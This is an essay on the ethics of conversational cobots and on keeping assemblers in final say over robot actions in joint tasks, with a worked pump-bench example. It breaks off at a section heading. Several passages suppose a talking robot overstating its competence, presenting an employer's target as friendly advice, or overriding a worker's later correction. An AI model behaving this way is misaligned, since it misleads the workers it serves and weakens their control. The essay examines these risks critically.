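# Ethics of conversational collaborative robots: keeping humans in final say over actions in joint tasks

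## Conversational collaborative robots, joint tasks and the meaning of final say

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is built to work close to people on a shared task. A traditional industrial robot stands behind a barrier that keeps people out while it moves. A cobot can work without a barrier because its makers limit its speed and force, keep it light and round off its edges, or fit sensors and software that keep its movements safe when someone is near. Factories use cobots to load machines, help lift heavy parts and do assembly work that is hard on the body.

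A conversational cobot discusses a task with people, in speech or writing, while it does physical work. It can ask which of two parts a worker wants, propose a different order of steps, or object to an instruction. Any of these may change what the robot does next, so it is no longer obvious who is deciding. The ethical problem is how to benefit from this dialogue while the people in the task keep the final say over what the robot does.

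Workers had final say over the first cobots because the machines could not move on their own. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, two professors at Northwestern University, invented them in 1996, after General Motors sought a way to make robot-like equipment safe enough to work with people. The worker pushed the load while a computer steered it, so the job stopped when the worker stopped pushing. Later cobots had motors, and present-day cobot arms move by themselves, so the worker's control now has to come from software, buttons and rules about when the arm waits.

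The word "cobot" doesn't specify how dangerous a robot is or how closely it works with people. Robot safety standards don't define the term, because the danger depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. An arm that is probably harmless when sorting foam chips is dangerous with a cutting tool. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, distinguishes four levels of closeness between worker and robot, which are coexistence (no fence, but separate workspaces), sequential collaboration (taking turns on the same part), cooperation (both moving at once on the same part) and responsive collaboration (the robot adjusts to the worker's movements in real time). In most industrial uses, the worker and the cobot share a space but work independently or take turns, and the closer forms are still uncommon.

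### Two parties, one pump

In a pump factory, for example, a cobot might fetch a 3 kg pump housing from a rack and hold it at the bench while an assembler fits the cover and drives four screws. The assembler has the cover in one hand and the screwdriver in the other, so speaking is the easiest way to get the robot to turn or lower the housing. Before any screws are in, the robot could put the housing down again, losing only time, but halfway through, with two screws in, a sudden movement could jam the cover crooked or trap a finger.

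A joint action consists of interdependent actions by two or more parties that serve one common goal, as when two people lift a piano. Neither can do it alone, they have to lift at the same moment, and if one lets go early the other gets the weight. Psychology's usual working definition, from Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich's *Joint action* (2006), is looser and covers people coordinating their actions in space and time to change their surroundings. They proposed that success depends on sharing representations of the task, predicting what the other will do, and combining the predicted effects of both parties' actions. Butterfill (2017) notes that this definition is broader and simpler than the shared intentional agency that philosophers tend to study. Whether a robot could take part in shared intentional agency is open to dispute, but an assembler working with a robot arm needs control of the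 arm either way.

Sebanz and colleagues review two experiments relevant to work at the bench. In one, by Clark and Krych, pairs of people built Lego models, one giving instructions and the other assembling. They took longer and made more errors when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace. In the other, by Knoblich and Jordan, people had to keep a circle on top of a moving dot, using one button to speed the circle up and another to slow it down. Pairs with one button each eventually did as well as one person with both, but only if a tone sounded at each press, so that each partner could hear when the other had acted. All the partners were human, so applying the results to robots is an inference. But it seems fair to infer that an assembler who can neither see what the robot has picked out nor tell when it is about to move will coordinate badly with it, however well it talks.

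In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bütepage and Kragic (2017) distinguish three arrangements. In instruction, the human makes the decisions and the robot follows. In cooperation, the two share a goal but work independently on separate subtasks, like two cooks, one making the sauce and the other the vegetables. In collaboration, their actions depend on each other throughout, and each adapts to the other. In the pump job, fetching the housing is instruction by this scheme, and holding it during the screwdriving is collaboration. Bütepage and Kragic criticize research on robots for too often assuming a leader and a follower. They argue that equal roles make the work more efficient and reduce the person's mental load.

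I read this argument for equality narrowly, as leaving room for people to have the final say, though the two ideas are in tension. Equality can extend to who starts a step and who adjusts to whom. Roboticists call this mixed initiative, meaning that either the person or the robot may start, propose, accept or decline a step. For example, the robot can turn the housing unasked because the next screw is on the far side, and the assembler can still have a veto.

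### From a spoken instruction to a motion

Suppose the assembler says, "Bring me the housing and hold it with the opening toward me." Several pieces of software must run before the arm moves.

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text. It can run on a remote server or on the robot itself. NVIDIA, for example, describes a component that runs a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech model on a small onboard computer. A language model then works out from the text which action the speaker wants, on which object and where, and arranges the steps into a plan. For each step the planner calls a skill, which is a ready-made robot action. Here it might call skills to pick up, carry, turn and hold the housing. Motion control converts each skill into motor commands and keeps correcting them while the arm moves, since the arm must bear the weight of the housing and resist the push of the screwdriver.

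A safety layer separate from this chain enforces limits on things like speed and force, whatever the language model produces. It includes the safety-rated stop, a stop function that is engineered and verified to a safety standard and independent of the dialogue software. This separation protects the assembler from injury if the robot mishears a word, but it doesn't prevent the arm from carrying the wrong housing at a safe speed.

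In *How can I help you?*, Li, Park and colleagues (2021) describe Max, a voice assistant they built to work with a wheeled transport robot. Max sent the operator's speech to Google's recognition service and passed the transcript to a language model that the team had trained on factory dialogues. The model predicted an intent, such as delivering a package, and the values of "slots", such as the kind of box and the destination. A control program then sent the request to the robot, and Max gave a spoken reply. In the delivery test, Max needed two turns of dialogue to collect all the details.

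In a noisy workshop, Max got the intent wrong about 20% of the time and the slots about 30% of the time. In a quiet office, the rates were under 10% and under 5%. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so these figures are a poor guide to how a new cobot will perform. The gap between the two rooms is still relevant, because a test in an office may reveal little about performance in a factory. Slot errors need particular attention because the robot performs the right action on the wrong object, and the mistake is easy to miss until somebody checks the part number.

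Newer systems change the step between the spoken command and the robot's movement. The Japanese robot maker FANUC describes a system in which generative AI writes a Python program in response to the command, and the robot runs the program while sensing its surroundings. In one of the company's examples, the robot is told to roll a die and place it at the position matching the number that comes up, a task that used to take complicated conditional programming. This approach is far more flexible than a fixed list of intents, but its output is harder to check. An assembler can look over "pick up, carry, turn, hold" in a second or two, but not a page of code. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) presents voice control as a way for employees without specialized programming skills to adjust a process, so the people giving the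 orders will often be unable to read the program.

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction and output movements, so interpretation, planning and the choice of skill can merge into one step. Tech Briefs describes a Universal Robots product that gathers training data for these models while users guide the arm by hand through tasks such as packaging smartphones. Such a model may produce no written plan for the assembler to approve unless the designers add one.

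A person could intervene at each stage of the chain. A screen can show the transcript so that the assembler can correct a misheard word. The robot can state its interpretation and wait for a yes before it moves, which is called explicit confirmation. The assembler can strike out or reorder a step of the plan, stop or redirect the arm during the motion, and have the housing put back afterwards. Even before these stages, someone must decide whose voice counts, because a microphone on a workbench also picks up the person at the next bench. Li and colleagues list verifying the operator's authority as a future improvement, to prevent accidental or malicious commands.

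### What was on sale and in trials in 2025 and 2026

Makers mostly offer voice command or voice programming, in which the person speaks and the robot acts, with little sign of a discussion. FANUC America's *Physical AI* page lists programming by voice, in multiple languages, alongside the company's CRX cobot arms. For a show in May 2026, FANUC announced a demonstration in which an agent built on Google's Gemini Enterprise would run collaborative and non-collaborative robots as a single cell from plain-language instructions. According to FANUC, the agent accurately interprets ambiguous instructions and links them to camera images. This is convenient, but it is also a decision about control, because the robot could instead ask a clarification question when an instruction has more than one plausible meaning. The Next Web reported that FANUC had shipped more than 1,000 robots with "physical AI"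 capabilities since a trade fair in December 2025, a category much wider than voice control.

NEURA Robotics, a German company, makes a cobot arm called MAiRA that people can program by gesture and voice, according to TU Chemnitz, a university that uses it for research. The reseller Unchained Robotics lists one version at €39,500 before tax, so an arm of this family is an ordinary purchase for a factory. NEURA also has a humanoid robot with microphones, speakers and conversational AI. The company told The Robot Report that these features allow natural voice commands and interaction. In April 2026, NEURA and Amazon Web Services announced an agreement to bring robots that work alongside humans "from development into global deployment" (Amazon, 2026), which suggests that much of this work was still in development.

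A robot product can include AI without the robot being able to talk. For example, ABB added a language-model assistant to RobotStudio, its programming software, to help people prepare a robot's work at a computer. Brooks (2026) reports in *Cobots Growing More Collaborative, Gaining Intelligence* that Universal Robots has built AI into the control box, handheld teaching unit and tool mount of its cobots.

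Car factories are also testing humanoid robots. In June, BMW was expanding its tests at Spartanburg, South Carolina, and at Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). In August, The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reported experts' warnings that such machines may not deliver the efficiency gains their proponents claim. Together, these accounts are good evidence that robots that accept spoken orders are on the market, but because they come largely from makers and mostly concern commands, they are weak evidence that robots that propose, question and object are working on production lines.

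### How partners establish that they have understood each other

For a spoken instruction to succeed, the partners in a conversation must establish that it has been understood, a process called grounding. The standard account, Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan confirms. On this account, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara shows that she has understood it.

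The partners need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion. At the pump bench, "a bit lower" is precise enough while the assembler is finding a comfortable height, but not when a finger is between the cover and the housing.

Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states in which a listener may end up: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not hearing the words correctly, hearing the words but not grasping what the speaker meant, and understanding. These fit the software chain rather well. If speech recognition fails, the robot has the wrong words and should ask the assembler to repeat them. If it recognizes the words but picks the wrong housing, a repeat will not help, because the assembler will say the same thing again, so the robot has to ask which housing they meant.

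People show understanding by nodding or saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by going on to the relevant next turn, such as answering a question. For a robot, the relevant next turn is often a movement. Roboticists call this an implicit response, because the robot acts on its interpretation without first checking it. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who remarks to a robot, "It's dark in here." In the evening this is a request to turn on the lamp, and in the morning it is a request to open the curtains. In the paper's laboratory study with 32 people, participants found that implicit responses took the least effort when the robot had understood correctly. When it had not, they had to notice and repair the mistake themselves. Two people talking can usually fix a misunderstanding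 with a few more words, but the assembler at the bench learns of it only when the robot is already moving 3 kg of metal.

The assembler may also have to accept or reject a proposal from the robot. Grounding is necessary here but not enough, because "yeah" can mean "I follow you" without meaning "go ahead". Clark and Brennan treat such small acknowledgments as signs of understanding, which is different from consent. A robot that starts moving at the first "yeah" may therefore be acting without the assembler's agreement. Silence is an even weaker basis for action, since people normally look for positive evidence even of understanding, and an assembler who says nothing may just be concentrating on a screw.

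### Six powers

The people in a task have the final say when they can set its goal and can approve, change, refuse, stop and, where physically possible, undo each robot action. A robot can be designed to give people only some of these six powers. Someone with only a stop button cannot direct the robot and has to interrupt production to express any disagreement.

A power can also exist in the manual and be missing at the bench.

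| Power | At the pump bench | How it can fail in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the goal | The assembler decides that this pump gets its cover now | The robot works from a schedule that nobody at the bench can edit |
| Approve | The arm waits for a yes before it brings the housing over | The question comes in the middle of a screw, and the assembler says yes to be rid of it |
| Change | "Hold it lower and turn it left" | The software offers two fixed positions |
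| Refuse | "Not that one", and the housing stays on the rack | The robot repeats the proposal until it gets a yes |
| Stop | The arm halts and keeps its grip | The button is out of reach of someone with both hands full |
| Undo | The arm puts the housing back | A crooked screw has already ruined the thread |

When a person has the power to refuse a robot's action but can't use it, the reason is most often a lack of time. Suppose a robot arm carries the wrong housing from a rack to an assembler's bench at a quarter of a metre per second. The assembler needs one second to notice the mistake and say "no", and the software needs another second and a half to recognize the word and act on it. By then the arm has travelled more than 60 centimetres. If the rack is half a metre from the bench, the housing arrives before the assembler can stop it, even though the designer can truthfully say that the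 robot accepts "no".

A faster speech recognizer would help a little. Having the robot name the housing and wait before lifting it would help more, because the assembler could refuse while the part was still on the rack. However, this would add a pause to every fetch, including the many in which the robot had chosen the right housing.

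## Why speech changes who is in control

Being able to say "no" faster helps only if the assembler wants to say it, and a robot that talks can also influence whether they want to. Suppose the arm at the pump bench announces that the gasket is in place and the screws can go in. The assembler drives the screws without checking the gasket at a glance, as they normally would. Although they could have refused at any point, the robot in effect decided that the gasket was fine.

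### Trust the robot has not earned

According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, this risk comes from combining a body with a voice. A physical body makes people more inclined to trust a machine and comply with it, and the ability to use language makes it seem humanlike and intelligent. People are therefore likely to listen to a talking robot even on subjects where it has no competence. The column predicts that people will overtrust such robots far more than they overtrust smart speakers.

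It also predicts that people will trust the robot's moral judgment as well as its ability to do the job. In the column's example, a robot responds weakly or not at all to a sexist remark, and the people nearby take this as a sign that the remark was not serious. Similarly, if a workshop cobot comments on most steps but says nothing when an assembler skips an inspection, a trainee might conclude that the inspection is optional.

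The column asserts these effects without testing them, but they can be checked against experiments on persuasion by robots. Even if the effects are real, more trust is not always too much trust, because some people distrust machines that work well. However, a robot's competence varies by subject, and its voice doesn't reflect this. The arm can measure its own position very precisely and may have no sensor that can detect a badly seated gasket, yet it can report on both with the same confidence. A human colleague who hadn't looked at the gasket would probably hesitate. The column therefore asks roboticists to make robots state how much they know about a subject and how certain they are of a claim, and admit ignorance where necessary.

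There is little direct evidence on how a robot's speech affects who is in control. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to May 2024 and found 22 empirical studies of how robots affect people's autonomy or their sense of agency. Autonomy here mostly means acting willingly and in line with one's own values, while the sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. None examined how a robot's communication affects autonomy, and only three examined how it affects the sense of agency.

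Two results in the review are still suggestive. In an experiment with delivery robots, people felt more in control when the robot displayed the path it was about to take, and less in control when it displayed the path it expected them to take. Nobody had told them to follow that path, but they felt pressure to. In another experiment, people felt equally in control whether a human or a robot gave them instructions, and most in control when nobody did. If the first result carries over to speech, "I'm bringing the housing in from your left" should make the assembler feel more in control than "You'll fit the cover now". Both experiments measured how much control people felt they had, though, and an assembler can feel fully in control while approving everything the robot proposes.

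### The advice against language models

The column bluntly recommended that robotics researchers avoid using large language models to generate what robots say, because these models were often highly fluent but low in accuracy and appropriateness. That combination is especially bad for a listener already inclined to trust the robot.

In practice, researchers have been using language models to let robots converse. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people try a social robot that ran on a language model, alongside text and voice agents. One of the four kinds of task was negotiation, where the robot's choice of words can affect what a person agrees to. *LaMI* (2024) describes a framework that uses a language model to control a physical robot's speech and facial expressions, and leaves a comparison with rule-based methods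 to a later study. By February 2026 there was enough such work for a systematic review, *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026). Industrial systems that turn plain-language orders into robot programs are part of the same trend.

The advice is partly out of date, because language models are much more accurate than they were. But greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem of control, and could make it worse in one respect. An assembler who has heard 500 correct statements from the robot has little reason to check the next one, so a rare mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

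The recommendation covers only the robot's speech, so a designer could follow it and still use a language model to interpret what the assembler says. The robot would then reply in fixed sentences, such as "Left housing. Bring it?" These wouldn't help explain an unusual fault, but they would make the robot less likely to sound knowledgeable about things it can't sense. A sensible compromise might be to use fixed wording for anything that leads to a movement and allow freer speech elsewhere.

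### A machine cannot hold authority

The influence argument concerns how people react to robots, while the philosopher Seumas Miller considers what robots are entitled to. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), he holds that robots are not moral agents, cannot hold authority in an institution, and should remain instruments under human control.

Miller starts by defining joint action with five conditions, all of which must hold. They are easiest to follow in an example where two people carry a heavy pump housing to a bench. Miller says that present robots have no beliefs or intentions, but he doesn't check a robot against each condition. The right-hand column applies his claim to each one.

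| Condition | Two people carrying the housing | A robot arm in place of one of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts intentionally | Both mean to lift | The arm moves without intending anything |
| Each acts if and only if they believe the other has acted, is acting or will act | Neither lifts unless they think the other is lifting | A force sensor can make the arm's lift depend on the person's, but the arm has no belief about it |
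| Both have the same end and act to achieve it | Both want the housing on the bench | The arm has a function that people programmed into it |
| Both truly and mutually believe that each is doing their part | Each knows that the other is lifting, and that the other knows it too | The arm has sensor data about the person |
| Both truly and mutually believe that the second and third conditions hold | Each knows that they depend on each other and want the same result | The arm may store a model of the task, which is not a belief on Miller's account |

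On this reading, a robot fails all five conditions, although it can imitate the outward behavior involved in several of them. Miller calls what the person and the robot do together a "joint doing". The person acts for an end, the robot operates to serve a function, and the same result (the housing on the bench) satisfies both.

The argument about authority depends on distinguishing authority from causal control. A supervisor with authority over an assembler has the right to give certain instructions, and the assembler has a duty to follow them and can be asked to justify not doing so. People can start, stop or reprogram a robot arm, but they have no authority over it because it can't owe them anything. For the same reason, it has no right to give orders. When a cobot says "Fit the cover next," the assembler has a duty to comply only if a person with authority backs the instruction.

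One can dispute the premises. Some philosophers think a belief is any internal state that guides behavior in the right way, and on that view an arm that keeps track of the housing may well have beliefs about it. Miller limits the analysis to existing robots, and part of his description is already out of date. He says robots are restricted to specialized tasks governed by precise rules, which poorly describes a system that writes a new program in response to a spoken command.

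The case for human control can survive these objections. Even if a robot arm had beliefs, the assembler would still be the one whose fingers could be caught between the cover and the housing. A more serious gap is that "human control" doesn't specify which human. A robot that follows a production schedule and ignores everyone at the bench is under the control of whoever wrote the schedule. Miller's conclusion is therefore weaker than a requirement that the people in the task have final say.

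In the abstract of *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (CASSIS, 2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that a machine may have a good deal of independence in how it pursues its goals, but that at least one human always chooses those goals, and this person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. Most workers' AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. When a cobot suggests skipping a second check to save time, the assembler may take this as a helpful colleague's advice, although it reflects a manager's production target. A talking robot can thus pass on an employer's wishes without anyone realizing that they come from the employer.

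### Neither a tool nor a colleague

Evans and her colleagues object to the word "collaboration", but people had a reason for choosing it. "Tool" seems wrong for a cobot because the arm moves by itself, whereas someone using a screwdriver controls it the whole time. The arm's actions also complement the worker's, as when it holds a part at the right angle for welding.

Collaboration between people normally involves more. Three people carrying a wardrobe up a narrow staircase watch one another's grip and signs of strain, and talk as they go. They can also disagree about the route or lose their enthusiasm halfway up. Cobots have mostly done none of this. A conversational cobot comes somewhat closer because it can object to an instruction or propose another way, but it has no stake in the outcome and doesn't lose enthusiasm for the task.

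In practice, the division of labor has often been simpler. Wallace (2021) studied 15 Danish companies that used a total of 28 cobot arms from Universal Robots. No installation had a person and a cobot working on the same task at the same time. Companies tended to give the cobot as much of a task as was technically possible, which left some operators filling its trays and monitoring it. This falls short of the promise that cobots will take the dull work and leave people the interesting part.

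Installations often succeeded because of the workers' own skill. At one company, a programmer could not get a cobot to grind the edge of a glass plate properly until the operator physically taught her how. A worker who helps in this way may be helping to make their own job unnecessary. If the employer has promised that the cobot is only there to assist, the worker is wronged twice, by losing the job and by being deceived about it.

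The Baxter robot, which Rethink Robotics introduced in 2012, let workers pass on their skills unusually directly, by moving its arms through a task instead of going through a programmer. Rethink said users thought of Baxter as a "tireless apprentice". But an apprentice spends years learning from someone who remains the master, whereas Rethink said Baxter could be unpacked, trained and running in under an hour. Baxter ended up replacing few people. Its flexible joints made it imprecise and slow, and the company closed in 2018. Teaching a robot by moving its arms is still in use, including in the Universal Robots system for gathering training data.

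Speech could extend this copying to knowledge that people can put into words. Suppose the cobot asks, "Why did you tilt the cover first?" and the assembler explains that the thread catches otherwise. The answer helps with this pump, and it may also help train a robot that fits covers alone. The assembler cannot tell which purpose the question serves unless the employer says so.

Copying a skill doesn't always harm the person who has it. Charalambous and colleagues (2015) followed an aerospace company that automated a difficult weld with help from its manual welders, who spotted faults in the prototype. The welders did less welding afterward, though one of the researchers later had the impression that none had lost their job. This suggests that employers who want this kind of help should first tell workers how it could affect their jobs, even if the employer doesn't yet know how it will.

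### The case for social signals

The linguist Kerstin Fischer thinks cobots would be nearly useless as collaborators if they were made as machinelike as possible, even though a humanlike voice might invite too much trust. In *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, Fischer argues that joint work requires people to coordinate on many levels at once, and that spelling everything out is slow and tiring.

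Fischer's example is the sound "mm", which tells the speaker that the listener has heard enough to understand if the tone falls, and invites the speaker to go on if it rises. A robot that said "Please continue" instead would interrupt the speaker. Glances are also signals, since people use a partner's gaze to anticipate what the partner will do next. Fischer adds that a robot should produce such signals as well as understand them, because people infer what a machine can understand from how it behaves.

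In an experiment that Fischer reports, people taught a robotic wheelchair the names of places in an apartment. When they named the refrigerator, the wheelchair answered some of them with "I understood fridge. Is this where you want to be to open it?" and others with only the question. Although each person heard this kind of response only one to three times in 20 to 30 minutes, those who heard the longer version taught the wheelchair fewer places (6 on average, against 10), talked to it less and finished sooner. Fischer explains this by arguing that a robot that says it has understood implies that it might easily not have.

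This is a serious drawback of having a cobot confirm every instruction. But the experiment measured how much people engaged with the wheelchair, and a person can engage a great deal with a machine that has misunderstood them. Some caution may even have been appropriate. In the shorter version, the wheelchair still asked about opening something, which gave evidence that it had understood "fridge" and left the decision to the person. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against clumsy confirmation than against asking at all. A cobot could similarly ask "Opening toward you?" before it turns the housing.

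Fischer also limits the argument to collaborations in human spaces, on human activities, with people who have no special training. An assembler can be trained, and may prefer a robot that keeps to the task, as some people in Fischer's research did. But an assembler with both hands full needs quick signals as much as anyone.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. The Communications of the ACM column warns mainly against social conversation and accepts that robots may need to talk about their tasks. A glance toward the housing before the arm moves helps the assembler predict the movement, unlike a question about their weekend. Fischer would also let robots express emotion where it helps coordination or where custom requires it, for instance when giving bad news. But Fischer concedes that a robot that asks "how are you feeling today?" in perfect speech seems able to understand the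 answer, when it may only pick out a keyword. A cobot should probably use the social signals that help people predict and direct it, and leave out those that mainly make it likable.

### Is "partner" a misleading word?

Much of the disagreement concerns what to call the robot. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* considers Betzler and Löschke's three criteria for being a colleague: equal status, the same kind of work, and a common purpose or institution. A cobot lacks equal status. But by the paper's account, a senior lecturer and a doctoral candidate are not colleagues either, and they can still work together. So a robot that isn't a colleague could still be a partner in some weaker sense.

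A cobot that holds a housing steady against a screwdriver is a partner in the sense that it contributes to the same result as the worker and adjusts to what the worker does. The word is misleading when it leads people to expect what they would from a human partner, such as keeping an agreement and caring if they get hurt. An assembler who thinks "it wouldn't let me do that if it were dangerous" is relying on goodwill that the robot doesn't have. Confidence in a machine should rest on its record, such as how often it fetches the right part.

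Fischer responds to the charge of deception by arguing that whether people are deceived is an empirical question. Much research suggests that social responses to robots are largely automatic but controllable, and that even children know they are dealing with a machine. This is a good answer to the claim that people believe the robot is a person, but a weaker one to the worry about control, because an automatic response can lead someone to accept a proposal even if they would say, when asked, that the robot is only a machine. Labels also matter somewhat. Fischer cites a finding that people feel closer to a robot introduced as a member of their own group.

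Researchers have not agreed on what a robot is. *Where are we at?*, a review of ethics in human-robot collaboration, uses four views, including robots as moral agents and as a new species with a conscience. Factories don't need to resolve this question. They can call the machine a robot, tell workers who set its goals, and avoid introducing it as a new member of the team.

### What the person stands to lose

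Speech creates a safety risk that limits on speed and force do not cover, because those limits restrain only the robot's arm. If the robot wrongly says that a tool has stopped, the assembler may put a hand into it even though the arm never moves.

Robots' effects on workers' autonomy seem to depend on the job. In the studies that Glawe and colleagues review, robots reduced autonomy where tasks were repetitive and monotonous, and increased it where the work was social or done at a computer. Workers in another study associated help on request with more autonomy than either constant help or none. This favors a cobot that waits to be asked, although the evidence is sparse and little of it concerns talking robots. *Human-robot collaboration at work* (Skavron, Alce and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the psychological, social and ethical sides of such work as under-explored.

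Workers need skill to exercise final say, as well as to earn a living. An assembler who has stopped fitting covers by hand will gradually lose the feel for when a screw is about to cross-thread. They can still refuse the robot's proposal, but they are less likely to know when they should.

Miller argues that only the people who operate, design and own a robot can be accountable for what it does, because the robot can't justify its conduct to anyone. This leaves open how to divide the blame among those people. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that each party can act rightly and the combined result can still be wrong. For example, the assembler asks for the housing "a bit lower" and then reaches under it for a dropped screw, just as the arm begins a slow and permitted descent. Neither action is wrong alone, but the arm couldn't detect the hand and the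 assembler couldn't tell when the arm would move. The fault therefore lies largely with the people who designed that arrangement.

Giving the assembler the final say can make the division of responsibility less fair if the assembler cannot use that power in practice. The assembler will be on record as having approved the action and will be the easiest person to blame. Responsibility should depend on what people could know and do at the time. An assembler who had two seconds to notice a wrong housing, under a production target that left no time for a second look, deserves less blame than the manager who set the target.

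## Dividing decisions between people and robot

An employer can prevent some disputes about blame by settling who decides what before the robot starts work. The person should make some decisions, the robot can make others alone, and the two can negotiate the rest during the job. The robot can't ask the assembler about everything, because it must choose a path, a grip and a speed just to bring over a single housing, and nobody could review all of those choices while also fitting covers.

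Decisions can be sorted by whether anyone can reverse the result, how badly it could hurt someone, and how much it changes the person's own work. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) sorts robot actions by reversibility. Moving a cup is fully reversible, rearranging furniture is partly reversible, and throwing something away is irreversible. Under the paper's rule, the robot must get fresh consent from a person before any irreversible action, even if it already has permission. The rule is sensible, but reversibility depends on the state of the job as well as the type of action. For example, putting the pump housing down is harmless only until the first screws are in.

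| Decision at the pump bench | Reversible? | Risk of injury | Effect on the assembler's work | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path of the empty arm back to the rack | Yes | Low | None | Robot |
| Fetching the next housing in the agreed order | Yes, at the cost of time | Low | Small | Robot, under a standing permission |
| Who fetches the screws, and who holds the cover | Yes | Low | Large | Negotiated |
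| Turning the housing while a hand is near it | The turn is, an injury may not be | High | Large | Assembler, each time |
| Forcing a cover that sits crooked | No | Moderate | Large | Assembler, each time |

The most serious entry in a row should determine whether a person or the robot decides. If the robot averaged the entries, it might turn the housing while someone's hand is next to it, because the turn is easy to reverse.

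### Why position matters more than force

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by which does it better. In a well-known list from 1951, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, people are better at judgment and adapting, and machines are better at speed and steady force. Engineers can't use a list like this to predict how people will feel about giving up a particular part of the job.

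In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested four ways for a person and a robot arm to divide two functions, moving a rotary tool over a surface and pressing it down. The robot arm held the tool, and 26 participants worked with it to remove simulated damage from the surface.

| Arrangement | Felt autonomy (1 to 21) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Time |
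| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person controls position and force | 20.5 | 24 | 0.18 | 110 s |
| Person controls position, robot controls force | 18.5 | 29 | 1.04 | 113 s |
| Robot controls position, person controls force | 6.5 | 66 | −0.01 | 109 s |
| Robot controls both, person supervises | 4.5 | 10 | 0.66 | 91 s |

Giving up control of force barely reduced people's sense of autonomy, but giving up control of position reduced it by about two thirds. In both cases the person kept one of two functions, so the number of functions a person keeps is a poor measure of control. Mol and colleagues suggest that position feels more important because it determines where the work happens, while force only determines how intensely. At the pump bench, this favors letting the arm bear the weight while the assembler sets the height and angle.

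People felt least autonomous when they only supervised, yet they ranked supervising second for acceptance. It was fast and took little effort. The researchers deliberately made the robot stray off the damaged area, and people could press a button when it did. People may therefore accept a loss of control that they clearly notice. The sessions were short, though, and acceptance might fall over months of supervising. The autonomy score comes from a new questionnaire that is not yet fully validated.

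These divisions stayed fixed during each trial. In a real job, the assembler might want to hold the housing for one awkward cover and then hand it back. Roboticists call an arrangement that allows such changes variable autonomy. People usually use buttons for this, but Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, proposed using speech. They had 12 people direct three simulated robots, each run by GPT-4, in virtual reality. Most participants came with fixed ideas of how to talk to a robot and seldom explored what these robots could understand. Models have improved greatly since then, but an assembler who doesn't know the division can be changed still won't try to change it.

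### How MICoBot divides a task

In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built MICoBot, a robot system that negotiates in speech over who does each step.

The system makes decisions at three levels. The top level, the meta-planner, is a language model (GPT-4o) that receives the person's latest words, the state of the room and the task plan. It writes a short program that turns the person's spoken wishes into constraints and sets a strategy, such as proposing to split a step. The middle level, the planner, runs this program, compares all the ways to divide the remaining steps that satisfy the constraints, and picks the one that scores best. The bottom level, the action executor, either moves the robot or writes a sentence for it to say.

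The planner measures cost in time. It estimates the robot's time from simulated attempts, counting a failed attempt as the maximum time allowed, so a step at which the robot usually fails looks very slow. It assumes that the person never fails. The cost of a step is then:

- (α ÷ p) × the person's time, if the person does it
- the robot's time, if the robot does it

Here α is the value of human effort relative to robot effort, and p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to do the step.

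Suppose that fetching a bowl would take the person 10 units of time and the robot 30, and that α is 2. If p is 0.8, the person's weighted time is 2 ÷ 0.8 × 10 = 25, which is less than 30, so the robot asks for help. If p is 0.5, the person's weighted time is 40, so the robot fetches the bowl itself. The two options are equal at p = 2/3, where the person's weighted time is also 30. If the person says "I will do this one", the planner considers only plans in which the person does that step, regardless of the weighted times.

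In the trials with people, α was 10. At that value, the planner would give the human step in this example a cost of at least 100, so the robot would always fetch the bowl. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for illustration, and the planner began by giving all five steps to the person. Whoever sets α therefore decides how much work the robot will try to pass to people. An employer who valued robot time above workers' time could choose a low α, and the assembler would hear only polite requests, with no indication of that choice.

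A language model estimates p from the conversation so far. In one trial, p fell to 0.05 after two refusals, then rose to 0.8 after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors and the person agreed to help twice. Even a "thank you" raised it. But a person who refuses to do a step may not want the robot to do it either. An assembler who says "not now" when a robot asks them to drive the screws may want the screws to wait. Under the formula, that refusal counts as a reason for the robot to go ahead, unless the meta-planner turns it into a constraint.

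The formula also has no term for harm, so it treats a failure as lost time whether the robot missed the bowl or broke it. A planner like this therefore suits the negotiable decisions in the first table, but the dangerous or irreversible ones need fixed rules that the planner's estimates cannot override.

When no plan satisfies all the constraints, the planner drops the newest one and tries again, and the robot explains what it can't do. This makes sense when the newest wish is impossible, such as having the robot cut open a package, but it works badly when people change their minds. If an assembler says "you hold all the housings today" at eight o'clock and "let me hold this one" at ten, the planner will drop the correction unless the meta-planner has already replaced the older wish. The software also tries again without the person's latest words if the meta-planner writes unusable code three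 times in a row. Pausing to ask which wish still holds would better protect the person's final say.

### What the MICoBot trial measured

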